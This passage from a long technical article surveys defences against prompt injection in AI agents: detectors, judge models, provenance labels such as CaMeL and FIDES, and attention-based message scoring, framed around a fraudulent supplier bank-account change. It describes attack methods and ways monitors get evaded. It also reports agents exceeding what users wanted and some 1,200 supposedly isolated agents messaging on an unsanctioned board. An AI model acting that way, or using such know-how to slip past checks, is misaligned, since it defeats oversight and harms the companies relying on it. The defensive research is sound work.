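Liu chose each threshold on the same harmless outputs used in the test, and the attacks were fixed, so real detection rates are likely to be lower. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapt to a defence pushed detection well below the reported rates for several common filters, and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found no model that fully resisted such attacks. The false-flag results do not depend on the attacker, and the detectors ranked fairly similarly by false flags on the two agent benchmarks. A company that runs a detector on its own harmless tool outputs before deployment can therefore learn a good deal about false flags, but much less about the attacks the detector will miss.

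How the system handles flagged text also matters, because some filters discard the whole email or document, including the data the agent needed. Under one attack, an agent with the PromptGuard filter completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026).

PIPETTE, the article's main subject, is an alternative that trains the agent itself to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ordinary injections on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against the two small models trained this way, and one of them completed 64.95% of attack-free tasks, up from 61.86%. Persistent attackers still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 especially difficult cases. The same researchers found that training on a larger collection of attacks often gave a weaker defence, apparently because many of the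 attacks were rewordings of a few tricks.

### A second model that knows the task

A judge model receives the agent's task along with the tool output, whereas a typical classifier receives only the output. If the research agent's task is to update supplier records, a statement about who needs approval is out of place, and the judge may flag the note for that reason even if its wording resembles no known attack.

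Liu tried this with two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each was given the user's request and one tool output, and was asked whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. At a 1% false-positive rate, Qwen caught 57.4% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 54.3% on τ-bench, while Llama caught 55.3% and 78.3%. The best dedicated classifiers caught more and cost less to run. But both models are small and date from 2024, and a current model might well do better.

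The results also depend heavily on what the judge model is asked. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a judge with four differently worded prompts. The judge detected 11% of indirect injections with the least sensitive prompt and 93% with the most sensitive, but its false flags rose from 1.4% to 18.9%. Liu's prompt asked about unwanted actions, and the Qwen judge caught only 1% of the BIPIA attacks that changed how the model answered the user's own question.

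The false account number is harder still to detect, because a new bank account is normal input for an agent that updates supplier records. A good judge might notice that the change came two days before a large payment, a common pattern in fraud. That would justify phoning the supplier, but it would not show that the number was false.

### Whether the checking model can be misled

A model that checks hostile text has to read it, so text that misleads the agent might also mislead the checker. This objection is serious, particularly if the agent and the checker are versions of the same model.

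One way to limit the damage from an attack on the checker is to give it very little power. If it has no tools and can answer only "yes" or "no", a successful attack can only produce a wrong approval. The company is no worse off than it would be without the checker, unless it relaxed other controls because it had the checker. In practice, companies add checkers partly to relax other controls, so limiting the checker's power protects them less than it seems to.

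A better defense is to keep the hostile text away from the checker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge for the company's coding agent that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but no tool outputs. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations either, so a hijacked agent can't use them to justify an action. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the judge never reads the file, but it can block the attempt because the user didn't ask for it.

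This protection also hides the source of each value from the judge. Given an order to replace the supplier's account number, the judge could not determine whether the new number came from the user, the supplier or a stranger's web page. A label recording the source could provide that information without exposing the judge to the text.

Auto mode also has a probe that does read the tool outputs, and adds a warning to any that look like an attack. To succeed, an injection has to get past the probe and then make the agent propose an action that the judge accepts. The chance of this is

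P(probe misses) × P(judge misses, given that the probe missed)

The judge may miss a larger share of the attacks that pass the probe than of attacks in general, because attacks subtle enough to pass the probe may also lead to less obvious actions. Withholding the tool outputs from the judge should make its misses less correlated with the probe's, but does not guarantee that they are independent.

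Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the agent at Anthropic. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge, which never sees hostile text, had identified the danger but wrongly classified something the user said as consent.

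The system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July 2026, shows how much protection such safeguards add for a more recent model. The table gives the results with extended thinking turned on. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without → with safeguards | Broken scenarios, without → with safeguards |
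|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, with probes | 200 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer, with probes | 200 | 0.54% → 0.25% | 1 → 1 of 14 |
| Browsing, with auto mode | 10 | 3.70% → 0% | 11 → 0 of 129 |

These are Anthropic's own tests, and it gives no false-flag rates for them. The zero for browsing applies to a fixed set of scenarios, and Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an attack outside such a set that worked in several of a small number of runs. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the probes. In the coding test, the older Opus 4.8 with probes let through 2.09% of attempts, almost four times the rate for Opus 5 without them.

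The Opus 5 card also compares models from several developers on 1,130 attacks selected from a public competition. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A company using an older or less resistant model therefore depends more on its filters, and on rules that hold even when the filters fail.

### When to check again

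Here, "continuous" checking means that particular events trigger a new check. For each tool call, the system checks the proposed action before it runs and the output before it enters the model's context.

A handoff between agents can also trigger a check. Anthropic runs its judge when the main agent delegates work to a subagent, because the subagent receives the main agent's instruction as if it came from the user. When the subagent returns its results, the judge checks the subagent's full history of actions, because something the subagent read along the way may have hijacked it. If the judge flags the history, the main agent receives the results with a warning.

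Writing to memory should also trigger a check, since bad text can persist there. But an account number that was correct in March may be out of date by October, so the payment agent should check it again before paying.

An MCP server sends a description of each tool, which the model reads as part of its context. Whoever runs the server can change that description after the company has approved it. The agent's software can store a hash of the approved version and, if the description no longer matches it, suspend the tool until someone has reviewed the change.

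All this takes time, although format checks and simple rules cost almost nothing beside a call to a model. Anthropic reduces the delay by running its judge in two stages. A quick stage answers yes or no without reasoning, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the quick one flags. If the stages take a and b seconds, and the quick one flags a fraction f of actions, the average delay per action is

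a + f × b

The quick stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in Anthropic's test. If, for illustration, the quick stage takes 0.3 seconds and reasoning about a flagged action takes another 5, the average is about 0.73 seconds per harmless action, or two and a half minutes over 200 actions. Reasoning about every action would take nearly 17 minutes. The second stage cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of missed cases among the 52 real ones from 6.6% to 17%.

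Some actions can skip the judge. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the user's project without calling the judge, since reading changes nothing and the user can review the edits later. A false block also does less harm when the agent can try another approach. Auto mode returns the reason for the block and lets the agent continue, so the user doesn't lose the whole task.

### Channels the checks do not cover

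A check protects only the channels that pass through an enforcement point. If the company's research agent and payment agent can both write to a shared folder, that folder is an unchecked channel even if the company inspects the messages the research agent sends to the payment agent. A comment in a database record or a calendar entry is another. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board.

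An administrator can list the known channels between agents and close the rest by denying network access and giving each agent its own storage, but agents may still find unlisted channels. It is therefore safer to check text as it enters a model's context than to check only the official route between two agents. For example, a note left in a shared folder never passes through the message gateway, but the software around the model can check the note when a payment agent opens the file.

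## Labels that record where data came from

A provenance label is a mark attached to data that records its source and carries over to anything derived from that data. Claude Code's judge could use such a label to check where an account number came from. The company sets a trust level for each source in advance, perhaps "trusted" for the user's request and "untrusted" for anything an outside server returns.

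A label records a fact about origin, such as "this number came from the supplier's API", and ordinary code can carry it from step to step by a fixed rule. A trust score instead estimates how reliable the number is, and two sensible methods can produce different scores. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, argue for limiting an agent's tool calls by provenance that cryptography can establish, rather than by a judgement of how plausible each call looks.

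### The lowest level among the inputs

When a system derives new data from several inputs, the result takes the lowest trust level among them. If L(x) is the level of x, and z derives from x₁ to xₙ, then

L(z) = min(L(x₁), …, L(xₙ))

The rule goes back to Kenneth Biba, who worked on computer security at the MITRE Corporation in the mid-1970s. His integrity model protected data from corruption by less reliable sources, whereas the best-known security model of the time protected secrets. Under one of his policies, the "low-water mark", a program may read anything, but its integrity level drops to that of the least reliable data it has read. It then cannot write to anything above its new level. An agent that has just read a web page into its context is in much the same position. Brauchler gives the modern version in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk for security professionals, saying that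 a language model deserves trust "exactly as much as the least trusted input it receives".

When trust scores are combined by taking the minimum instead of a weighted sum, nine trusted documents cannot offset one untrusted page. The rule is this harsh because a single hostile paragraph can determine a model's whole output, and there is no reliable way to tell which inputs the model used.

Labels can also track secrecy by listing who may read each document. Only people who may read all of the inputs may read data derived from them. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

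In the bank-account case, the payment order contains an amount, a supplier's name and an account number. The amount and name come from the company's purchasing records, which the company labels trusted. The account number comes from the supplier's API, so it starts out untrusted, and it stays untrusted when the research agent copies it into a report and the payment agent copies it into the order. If the company's policy requires a trusted account number for every payment, the policy engine blocks the order. This decision depends on the label, not on a classifier or model judging the text, so the attacker gains nothing by wording it better. The engine would also block the order if the supplier really had changed banks.

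### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted data, an idea Simon Willison had proposed two years earlier. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

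1. A privileged model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program and stores the email in a variable. The privileged model never sees its contents.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter records that the address derives from the email.
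5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks the policy, which requires a trusted recipient. If the address isn't trusted, the interpreter can ask the user.

The first three steps protect the choice and order of actions. An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step, because the program existed before any model read the email. But the email could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the program would send the reminder there. The last two steps deal with this weakness in Willison's original design.

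The planner can undo the separation by writing a program that takes its instructions from data. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks switched off, on a task that told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, which carried out whatever the file listed. Anyone who could write to the file could therefore control the agent, and two attacks succeeded this way.

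Label tracking is also easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL changes a variable's label only on the branch that a program takes. Suppose a program changes a public variable only when a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label, even though its value now reveals something about the balance. Their language for agents, LLMbda, has a machine-checked proof that labelled data cannot influence results it should not reach, unless the program explicitly changes a label. The proof does not cover what an attacker may learn from whether a program finishes.

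### FIDES

CaMeL fixes its plan in advance, whereas FIDES, a Microsoft system, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the results of earlier ones. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES labels both the context and each piece of data. An integrity label records how far to trust the data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it.

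When a tool returns an email, FIDES compares each field's label with the context's label. It adds a trusted timestamp directly to the context. The untrusted body would lower the context's trust level, so FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, have a quarantined model extract something from it, or open it. Opening it makes the context untrusted, along with every action the model chooses afterwards.

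Before each tool call, the policy engine applies two kinds of rule. An action with real consequences needs a trusted context, and data may go only to people entitled to read it. The rules can treat each of the call's arguments separately. For example, they might let an agent send text from a web page to a colleague, as long as the web page didn't influence the choice of recipient.

### Security and tasks completed

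Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with the model GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
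| Basic, with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The result of zero successful attacks depends partly on how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. The result shows that the rules hold once the labels are right, but leaves open whether a company would label its data correctly.

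Independent runs of CaMeL show a similar trade-off between security and task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks on AgentDojo but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The SecureClaw system, which keeps the step-by-step loop, completed 59 but let a small share of attacks succeed. On the banking tasks, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL with its checks on blocked every attack in the runs that finished and completed 18 of 48 ordinary runs. Switching the checks off roughly doubled the completions but let some attacks through. An earlier survey, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), called CaMeL's task performance "comparable", which now looks too generous when its strict policies are on.

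Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons unfairly favor the undefended agent. In practice, a company would require a person to approve each of that agent's consequential actions, so a fair comparison counts the tasks each agent finishes without any approval. By that measure, using the model o3-mini, the basic agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks, the same agent with labels 35.5%, and FIDES 50.1%. Prudentia, their extension of FIDES, completed 59.1%. It tells the planner about the labels and policies so that the planner can avoid violating them. Labels therefore increase what an agent can do alone at a company that would otherwise require approvals. The performance loss in the table applies to a company that would have let the agent act unchecked.

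### When everything becomes untrusted

Under the minimum rule, a label can fall but never rise. If a share p of tool outputs is untrusted, and the outputs are independent, the chance that a context is still trusted after n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If one output in ten is untrusted, the chance that the context is still trusted after 20 outputs is about 12%. A long task would then usually end with an untrusted context and no permission to take important actions. Researchers call this label creep. The basic agent in the table shows the effect, completing 93.3% of chat tasks without labels and checks but only 20.0% with them.

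Isolation, as in CaMeL and FIDES, keeps untrusted text out of the planner's context so that the context's label does not fall. This works when the agent can choose its steps without knowing what the text contains. Costa and colleagues count 95% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 90% of its travel tasks as meeting this condition, but only about 56% of the banking tasks and 57% of the chat tasks. In the rest, such as "do what this email asks", the next step depends on the text. Isolation also leaves the hidden value's label unchanged, so the policy engine would still block a payment to the supplier's new account.

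Another approach is to let the planner see a small typed value extracted from the text. FIDES can record the type in the label, so a policy may accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would reject an untrusted sentence. Suppose an agent is asked to add any meeting requests in an email to a calendar. The quarantined model first answers whether the email contains one. The planner sees only that yes-or-no answer, decides to create the event, and passes the details on in a variable it never opens. Costa and colleagues did not use typed extraction in their AgentDojo tests, so those results don't measure how well it works. Typed extraction also can't protect the payment, because a false account number has the same type as a real one.

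A less strict system could pass on only the labels of inputs that seem to have influenced the model's output. According to *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), this reduces label creep. But the system has to estimate that influence, and if the estimate is wrong, an output shaped by hostile text can keep a trusted label. The method therefore gives up some of the certainty that made labels attractive.

### Raising a label after a check

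The remaining option is to raise the label deliberately, which the security literature calls endorsement. Suppose an employee calls the supplier at the phone number already on file and confirms the new account. The software can then relabel the account number as trusted, and the payment goes through.

The upgrade should cover only what the employee checked. If the software upgraded the supplier's whole API response, it would also mark the free-text note as trusted, including any instruction hidden in it. The upgrade is also safer if it applies to only one supplier and one purpose, and if the software logs who made the check.

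Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, writes its plan, including any endorsements, before it reads untrusted data, so an attacker cannot add an endorsement later. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Randori completed about twice as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, Randori completed notably fewer, because some tasks require the agent to read a file and act on it.

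Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both successful attacks, the user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The plan endorsed the file without checking whether the request was genuine. The same attack failed when the file was not endorsed.

That total overstates the labels' contribution. In 97 of the 144 task-attack combinations, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so planning in advance was generally enough to stop it. Only the other 47 combinations were a real test of the labels.

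A person can also endorse data. In Prudentia, the user can approve an email containing ten tasks once instead of approving each of the ten resulting actions. This saves nine interruptions, but a user who overlooks a bad task in the email approves that task too.

### Labels that disappear between agents

Labels protect a system only if they stay attached to the data at each handoff. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL. They asked it to send a coworker a summary of some job applicants, and planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.

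The database agent and the coordinating agent both correctly kept the planted text in variables. But the data lost its "untrusted" label when the coordinator put its summary into a written instruction for the notification agent. The coordinator was that agent's user, so the agent's privileged model treated the whole message as a trusted request and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

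The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each message two channels. One holds a trusted instruction, which must not depend on any tool output. The other holds labelled values that the receiving planner cannot read. In the bank-account case, the research agent would send "update this supplier's account to the attached value" through the first channel and the account number, still labelled untrusted, through the second.

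Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks for each model and setting. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2% with separate copies of CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. Most of the gain came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without protection, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. The attacks were fixed, and the researchers warn that adaptive attackers might do better against the stronger models.

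On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by about 25 percentage points on average, and by about 14 points for the two strongest models. Nearly all of the drop came from CaMeL itself rather than from the second channel. These tests also ran without policies on the data. Without such policies, the planted instruction fails, but a false account number still reaches the payment tool. To block it, the company would need to add a rule that payment accounts must be trusted.

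### Resources an agent acquires

A tool call can return a password, a cloud server or another agent, any of which gives the system new powers. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only server. The payment, order and delivery receipt all pass their checks, but the agent receives an administrator credential with access to outside networks, which gives it far more power than intended.

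Their design separates receiving a resource from being able to use it:

1. The agent proposes the acquisition, and the system reserves the money or other inputs.
2. The system sends the request to the provider.
3. Whatever comes back goes into quarantine, where the agent cannot use it.
4. A resolver works out what the resource can actually do from authenticated records held by the provider.
5. The system compares those powers, together with everything else the agent has acquired, against the limits of the task. If they fit, it activates the resource.

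Even then, the agent receives only a handle, while the credential stays with a broker that checks each use. It is important to consider all the agent's acquisitions together because a combination of them can cause harm. Otherwise, an agent limited to one active helper could register four free ones under different names without triggering a spending limit.

In Zhu and Wang's tests, the rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a further test with real container software, both harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe cases started an unauthorised container. Zhu and Wang wrote these cases themselves, so the results show that the design behaves as specified but don't show whether it withstands attacks they had not thought of. The design also needs a provider that reports a resource's powers accurately and completely. Zhu and Wang examined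 32 units of documentation from five sources, and no single one supplied all the information that activation requires.

### False values from trusted sources

Labels depend on someone deciding which sources to trust. After three years of correct payments, the company might well label the supplier's API as trusted. The attacker's account number then arrives with a trusted label, and the payment goes through without breaking any rule. FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia all assume that the user and the tools are honest, so they also don't claim to stop an attack written into a tool's description.

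False data can also do harm without changing the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls one form of this branch steering. For example, if the plan of an agent that operates a computer includes closing cookie notices, an attacker can disguise a malicious advertisement as one, and the agent clicks on it while following its plan exactly. Similarly, Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which FIDES would deliver as usual.

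Garby and colleagues observe that four separately built systems fail on much the same few cases, such as the file with the false payment request, and conclude that these cases show a limit of the whole approach. Under this approach, neither label suits the supplier's API. If the company labels it trusted, it pays the attacker, and if it labels it untrusted, it stops every genuine change of bank until somebody has checked it. Two trust levels cannot represent a source that is usually but not always right. To use such a source, the company would have to estimate how likely a particular message is to be true.

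## Scoring the trustworthiness of a single message

A message score is a number that software computes from one message and its context before the receiving agent acts on the message. In the supplier case, the company wants the score to be the probability that the message is true, but it can only get a proxy, such as a language model's rating of how convincing the message is or a measure of how closely it resembles known attacks.

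One way to test a proxy is to score two versions of the research agent's report. Both say the supplier has changed banks and give an eight-digit account number, but the number is the supplier's real new account in one version and the attacker's account in the other. A useful score would rank the genuine version higher.

### What a score can measure

The easiest way to score a message is to ask a language model to rate it. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of agents in games where their interests partly conflict, uses a model to rate each message's clarity, credibility, persuasiveness and consistency with the speaker's actions. Separate ratings make sense because a clear and persuasive message can still be false.

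Such ratings can be consistent without being accurate. *Origins of City Reputation* (2026) compared an agent's ratings of online reviews with those of a more conventional text-analysis model. The two methods' rankings correlated at about 0.66 for credibility, but only about 0.24 for overall bias and at most 0.08 for plausibility. Three differently prompted versions of the agent agreed closely on overall trust, at 0.90 or above. Asking the same model again with a reworded prompt may therefore add little evidence.

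A rating can also miss problems that its rubric leaves out. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model that judged the work of a deployed transaction agent. The judge's alerts covered well under a quarter of the systematic problems that human reviewers found. It had often detected the others, but its rubric had no category for them, and it filed 113 of 114 under "brand voice".

Perplexity is cheaper, and measures how predictable a message is to a language model. For a message of n tokens (words or pieces of words) w₁ to wₙ in context C, it is

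PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁, C))

Garbled or out-of-place text has high perplexity, but a report with the attacker's account number should get about the same score as one with the supplier's real new number. A model that has seen neither number should give each digit a probability of roughly one in ten.

Trained classifiers have a similar weakness. *Beyond Pattern Matching* found that pattern-based detection caught 95% to 100% of data-theft attacks and explicit orders to ignore instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtle injections without obvious keywords. Neither version of the bank report contains an injection.

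*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026; unrelated to A-Trust, described below) trains a small model to pick out the parts of each tool output that the task needs. The agent receives those parts, which also become evidence for judging later outputs. The method suits tasks in which outside text contains instructions the agent needs. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of such tasks, it cut the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 37.80% to 4.37%, and the agent completed more tasks. But updating a supplier's account requires an account number, so the method would let the false number through and then treat it as evidence for judging later messages.

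A system can also score a message by whether other agents agree with it. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026) scores suspected agents by their consistency with statements from the remaining agents. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) updates an agent's weight using ρV + (1 − ρ)A, where V is a verifier's score and A is the agent's agreement with the majority. If the majority is wrong, the second term penalises an agent that is right.

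Agreement is also weak evidence when agents read each other's messages before answering. In an example from *6G Reasoning Agent Societies* (2026), two agents monitor a mobile phone cell. The first has no data on user traffic but reports a load score of 70 for it. The second has data that suggest a score near 35, but reports 52 after reading the first agent's message. An audit that checks only whether each agent had relevant data rejects the first score and accepts the second, even though the first agent's message distorted it.

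The remaining source is the model's internal signals, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading or writing text. Companies usually can't get these from a closed model they use through an API, but they can run a small open model alongside it as a scorer.

### How A-Trust scores a message

He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, took this approach with A-Trust, which scores messages by a model's attention weights. They drew six dimensions of trustworthiness from the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that people in conversation normally expect one another to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. They then built a data set of more than 20,000 messages, some harmless and the rest each violating exactly one dimension. The false claims came from FEVER, a fact-checking data set, and the biased statements from StereoSet, a data set of stereotypes.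 GPT-4o wrote the other violations.

The table shows how well A-Trust recognised each violation in this data set. A-Trust's scores estimate the probability of a violation, so a high score means low trust.

| Dimension | Typical violation | Threshold | Detection rate | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Off-topic content | 0.73 | 99% | 2% |
| Clarity | Vague or wordy phrasing | 0.95 | 98% | 9% |
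| Quality | Bad grammar or formatting | 0.70 | 95% | 6% |
| Logic | Contradictions or faulty reasoning | 0.60 | 95% | 9% |
| Bias | Prejudice or favouritism | 0.35 | 93% | 10% |
| Fact | A false claim | 0.56 | 91% | 33% |

An attention head is a part of the model that gives each earlier token a weight, which determines how much that token contributes to the next step of the computation. Llama 3.1 8B, the default scorer, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. A-Trust works as follows:

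1. The scorer reads the task, a harmless agent profile, the earlier messages and the new message M.
2. For head h in layer l, the software takes the weights αᵢ that run from the last token of the input to each token of M, and computes their geometric mean: Aₗₕ(M) = (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)^(1/n).
3. It averages each head's result over all 32 layers, which leaves 32 numbers, A₁(M) to A₃₂(M).
4. Six logistic regressions, one per dimension, turn these numbers into probabilities. For dimension r, the probability of a violation is s_r = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_r + Σ w_rh A_h(M)))), where training sets b_r and the weights w_rh.
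5. The system rejects the message if any of the six probabilities exceeds its threshold.

By default, each regression was trained on 1,500 messages that violated its dimension and 1,500 that did not. Messages with a violation generally received higher attention weights than harmless ones. Some heads responded most to one type of violation, such as head 2 to irrelevant messages and head 21 to unclear ones.

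The fact regression is by far the weakest. It flagged a third of the messages that contained no false claim, so He and colleagues gave it two thresholds in their main tests. The system accepts messages that score below the lower threshold, rejects those that score above the higher one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which checks them with a Google search.

### Tests with four attacks

The main tests used systems of Llama 3.1 8B agents in three structures: a chain of four agents, a complete network in which all four exchange messages, and a tree in which two parent agents have two children each. The tests covered four attacks. AiTM intercepts and rewrites messages so that the system refuses its task. AutoTransform changes an agent's profile so that the agent makes subtle errors, AutoInject adds errors to an agent's messages, and NetSafe spreads misinformation.

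On physics questions in the chain, A-Trust flagged 77.5% to 90.1% of attack messages, depending on the attack, and 7.1% of clean ones. Perplexity flagged 43.1% to 57.9% of attack messages and 4.8% of clean ones. A model asked to rate the six dimensions flagged 50.3% to 57.7% of attack messages and 9.4% of clean ones.

The true rate of false flags may be higher than 7.1%, because He and colleagues counted clean messages only on questions the system answered correctly. Even at 7.1%, an exchange of ten clean messages would have about a 52% chance of at least one false flag, if the flags were independent.

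The next table shows the results of filtering on the physics questions. The AiTM column gives the percentage of questions the system refused, and the other columns give the percentage it answered wrongly.

| Structure | Filter | No attack | AiTM | AutoTransform | AutoInject | NetSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | None | 41.7 | 92.5 | 69.3 | 62.6 | 67.7 |
| Chain | A-Trust | 43.8 | 14.1 | 51.4 | 47.1 | 46.4 |
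| Complete | None | 39.6 | 94.6 | 68.3 | 74.5 | 63.9 |
| Complete | A-Trust | 42.6 | 23.5 | 47.9 | 49.1 | 46.8 |
| Tree | None | 40.9 | 87.6 | 58.4 | 62.8 | 57.8 |
| Tree | A-Trust | 42.3 | 24.8 | 45.5 | 46.4 | 46.3 |

The first column is the baseline for the error rates, since these small models get about 40% of the questions wrong without any attack. In the complete network, AutoInject added 34.9 percentage points of error without a filter and 9.5 with A-Trust. A-Trust therefore removed nearly three quarters of the added error, although the total error rate was still 49.1%.

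The filter also had a cost. He and colleagues write that accuracy without an attack fell by less than 2% in every setting, but their own figures disagree:

| Error rate with no attack | Chain | Complete | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 41.7 → 43.8 | 39.6 → 42.6 | 40.9 → 42.3 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 35.9 → 37.5 | 28.7 → 32.8 | 29.5 → 31.1 |
| General reasoning (StrategyQA) | 34.3 → 36.2 | 32.2 → 34.9 | 34.8 → 36.7 |
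| Mathematics (MATH) | 47.6 → 50.6 | 43.8 → 44.6 | 46.2 → 48.6 |

The error rate rose by more than two points in six of the twelve settings, by 2.2 points on average, and by 4.1 points for programming in the complete network. The harm could be greater elsewhere. Several agents discussing one question can often recover from losing a message, but the research agent's report may be the only message with the supplier's new account number.

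The scorer can be weaker than the agents it monitors. When Llama 3.1 8B scored messages exchanged by GPT-4o agents, A-Trust caught 79.6% to 88.5% of attack messages on the physics questions and flagged 4.8% of clean ones. A-Trust averaged 0.41 seconds per message, compared with 0.053 seconds for perplexity and 11.71 seconds for prompted ratings.

None of the attackers adapted to the filter. He and colleagues discuss an attacker who would revise a message until its scores were low, but call this unrealistic because outsiders cannot query the trust system. That seems too optimistic, because anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B and the researchers have released their code and data. An attacker could build a close copy of the scorer and test messages against it. As with other filters tested on fixed attacks, the results are best read as detection rates for attackers who do not try to evade the filter.

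### What the threshold objective leaves out

To choose each threshold, He and colleagues maximise a sum of four rates. The true violation rate (TVR) is the detection rate D, and the false violation rate (FVR) is the false-flag rate F. The true benign rate (TBR) is the share of good messages accepted, and the false benign rate (FBR) is the share of bad messages accepted. But every good message is either flagged or accepted, so TBR = 1 − F, and likewise FBR = 1 − D. The objective therefore reduces to two rates:

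TVR + TBR − FVR − FBR = D + (1 − F) − F − (1 − D) = 2(D − F)

The published figures confirm this. For the logic dimension at a threshold of 0.60, D is 0.9510 and F is 0.0863, which gives 1.729. The paper reports 1.7292.

Maximising D − F treats one percentage point of detection as worth one percentage point of false flags, however rare bad messages are and whatever each mistake costs. Suppose a share π of messages is bad, a missed one costs m, and a false flag costs k. The expected cost per message is

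πm(1 − D) + (1 − π)kF

and minimising it is the same as maximising D − λF, where

λ = (1 − π)k / πm

A-Trust's objective is the special case λ = 1. It gives the least harmful threshold only if misjudging all the bad messages would do as much total harm as misjudging all the good ones.

According to its published rates, the logic detector catches 96.7% of violations at a threshold of 0.50 and falsely flags 10.9% of other messages. At 0.70, the rates are 90.9% and 6.2%. Suppose these rates hold for the company's messages, one message in 1,000 is bad, and each false flag takes $20 of an employee's time. If a missed message costs $40,000, λ is about 0.5, and the expected cost per message is about $3.51 at the lower threshold, $4.88 at the higher one, and $40 with no filter. If a missed message costs only $200, λ is about 100. The higher threshold is then better than the lower one, at about $1.26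 per message, but having no filter costs only $0.20. The company should therefore set the threshold based on what the message could lead to, and for some messages it should not use the score at all.

Rejecting a message that fails any one dimension creates another problem, because tuning each threshold separately does not control the false flags from all six together. If the flags in the first table were independent, the share of good messages with at least one would be

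1 − (0.98 × 0.91 × 0.94 × 0.91 × 0.90 × 0.67) ≈ 54%

The tests found far fewer false flags, probably in part because the "good" messages used to calculate each rate in that table include some that violate another dimension. The search-based fact check probably helped too. A company that adopts the rule should still measure the whole filter's false-flag rate on its own messages.

### Whether a well-formed message is an honest one

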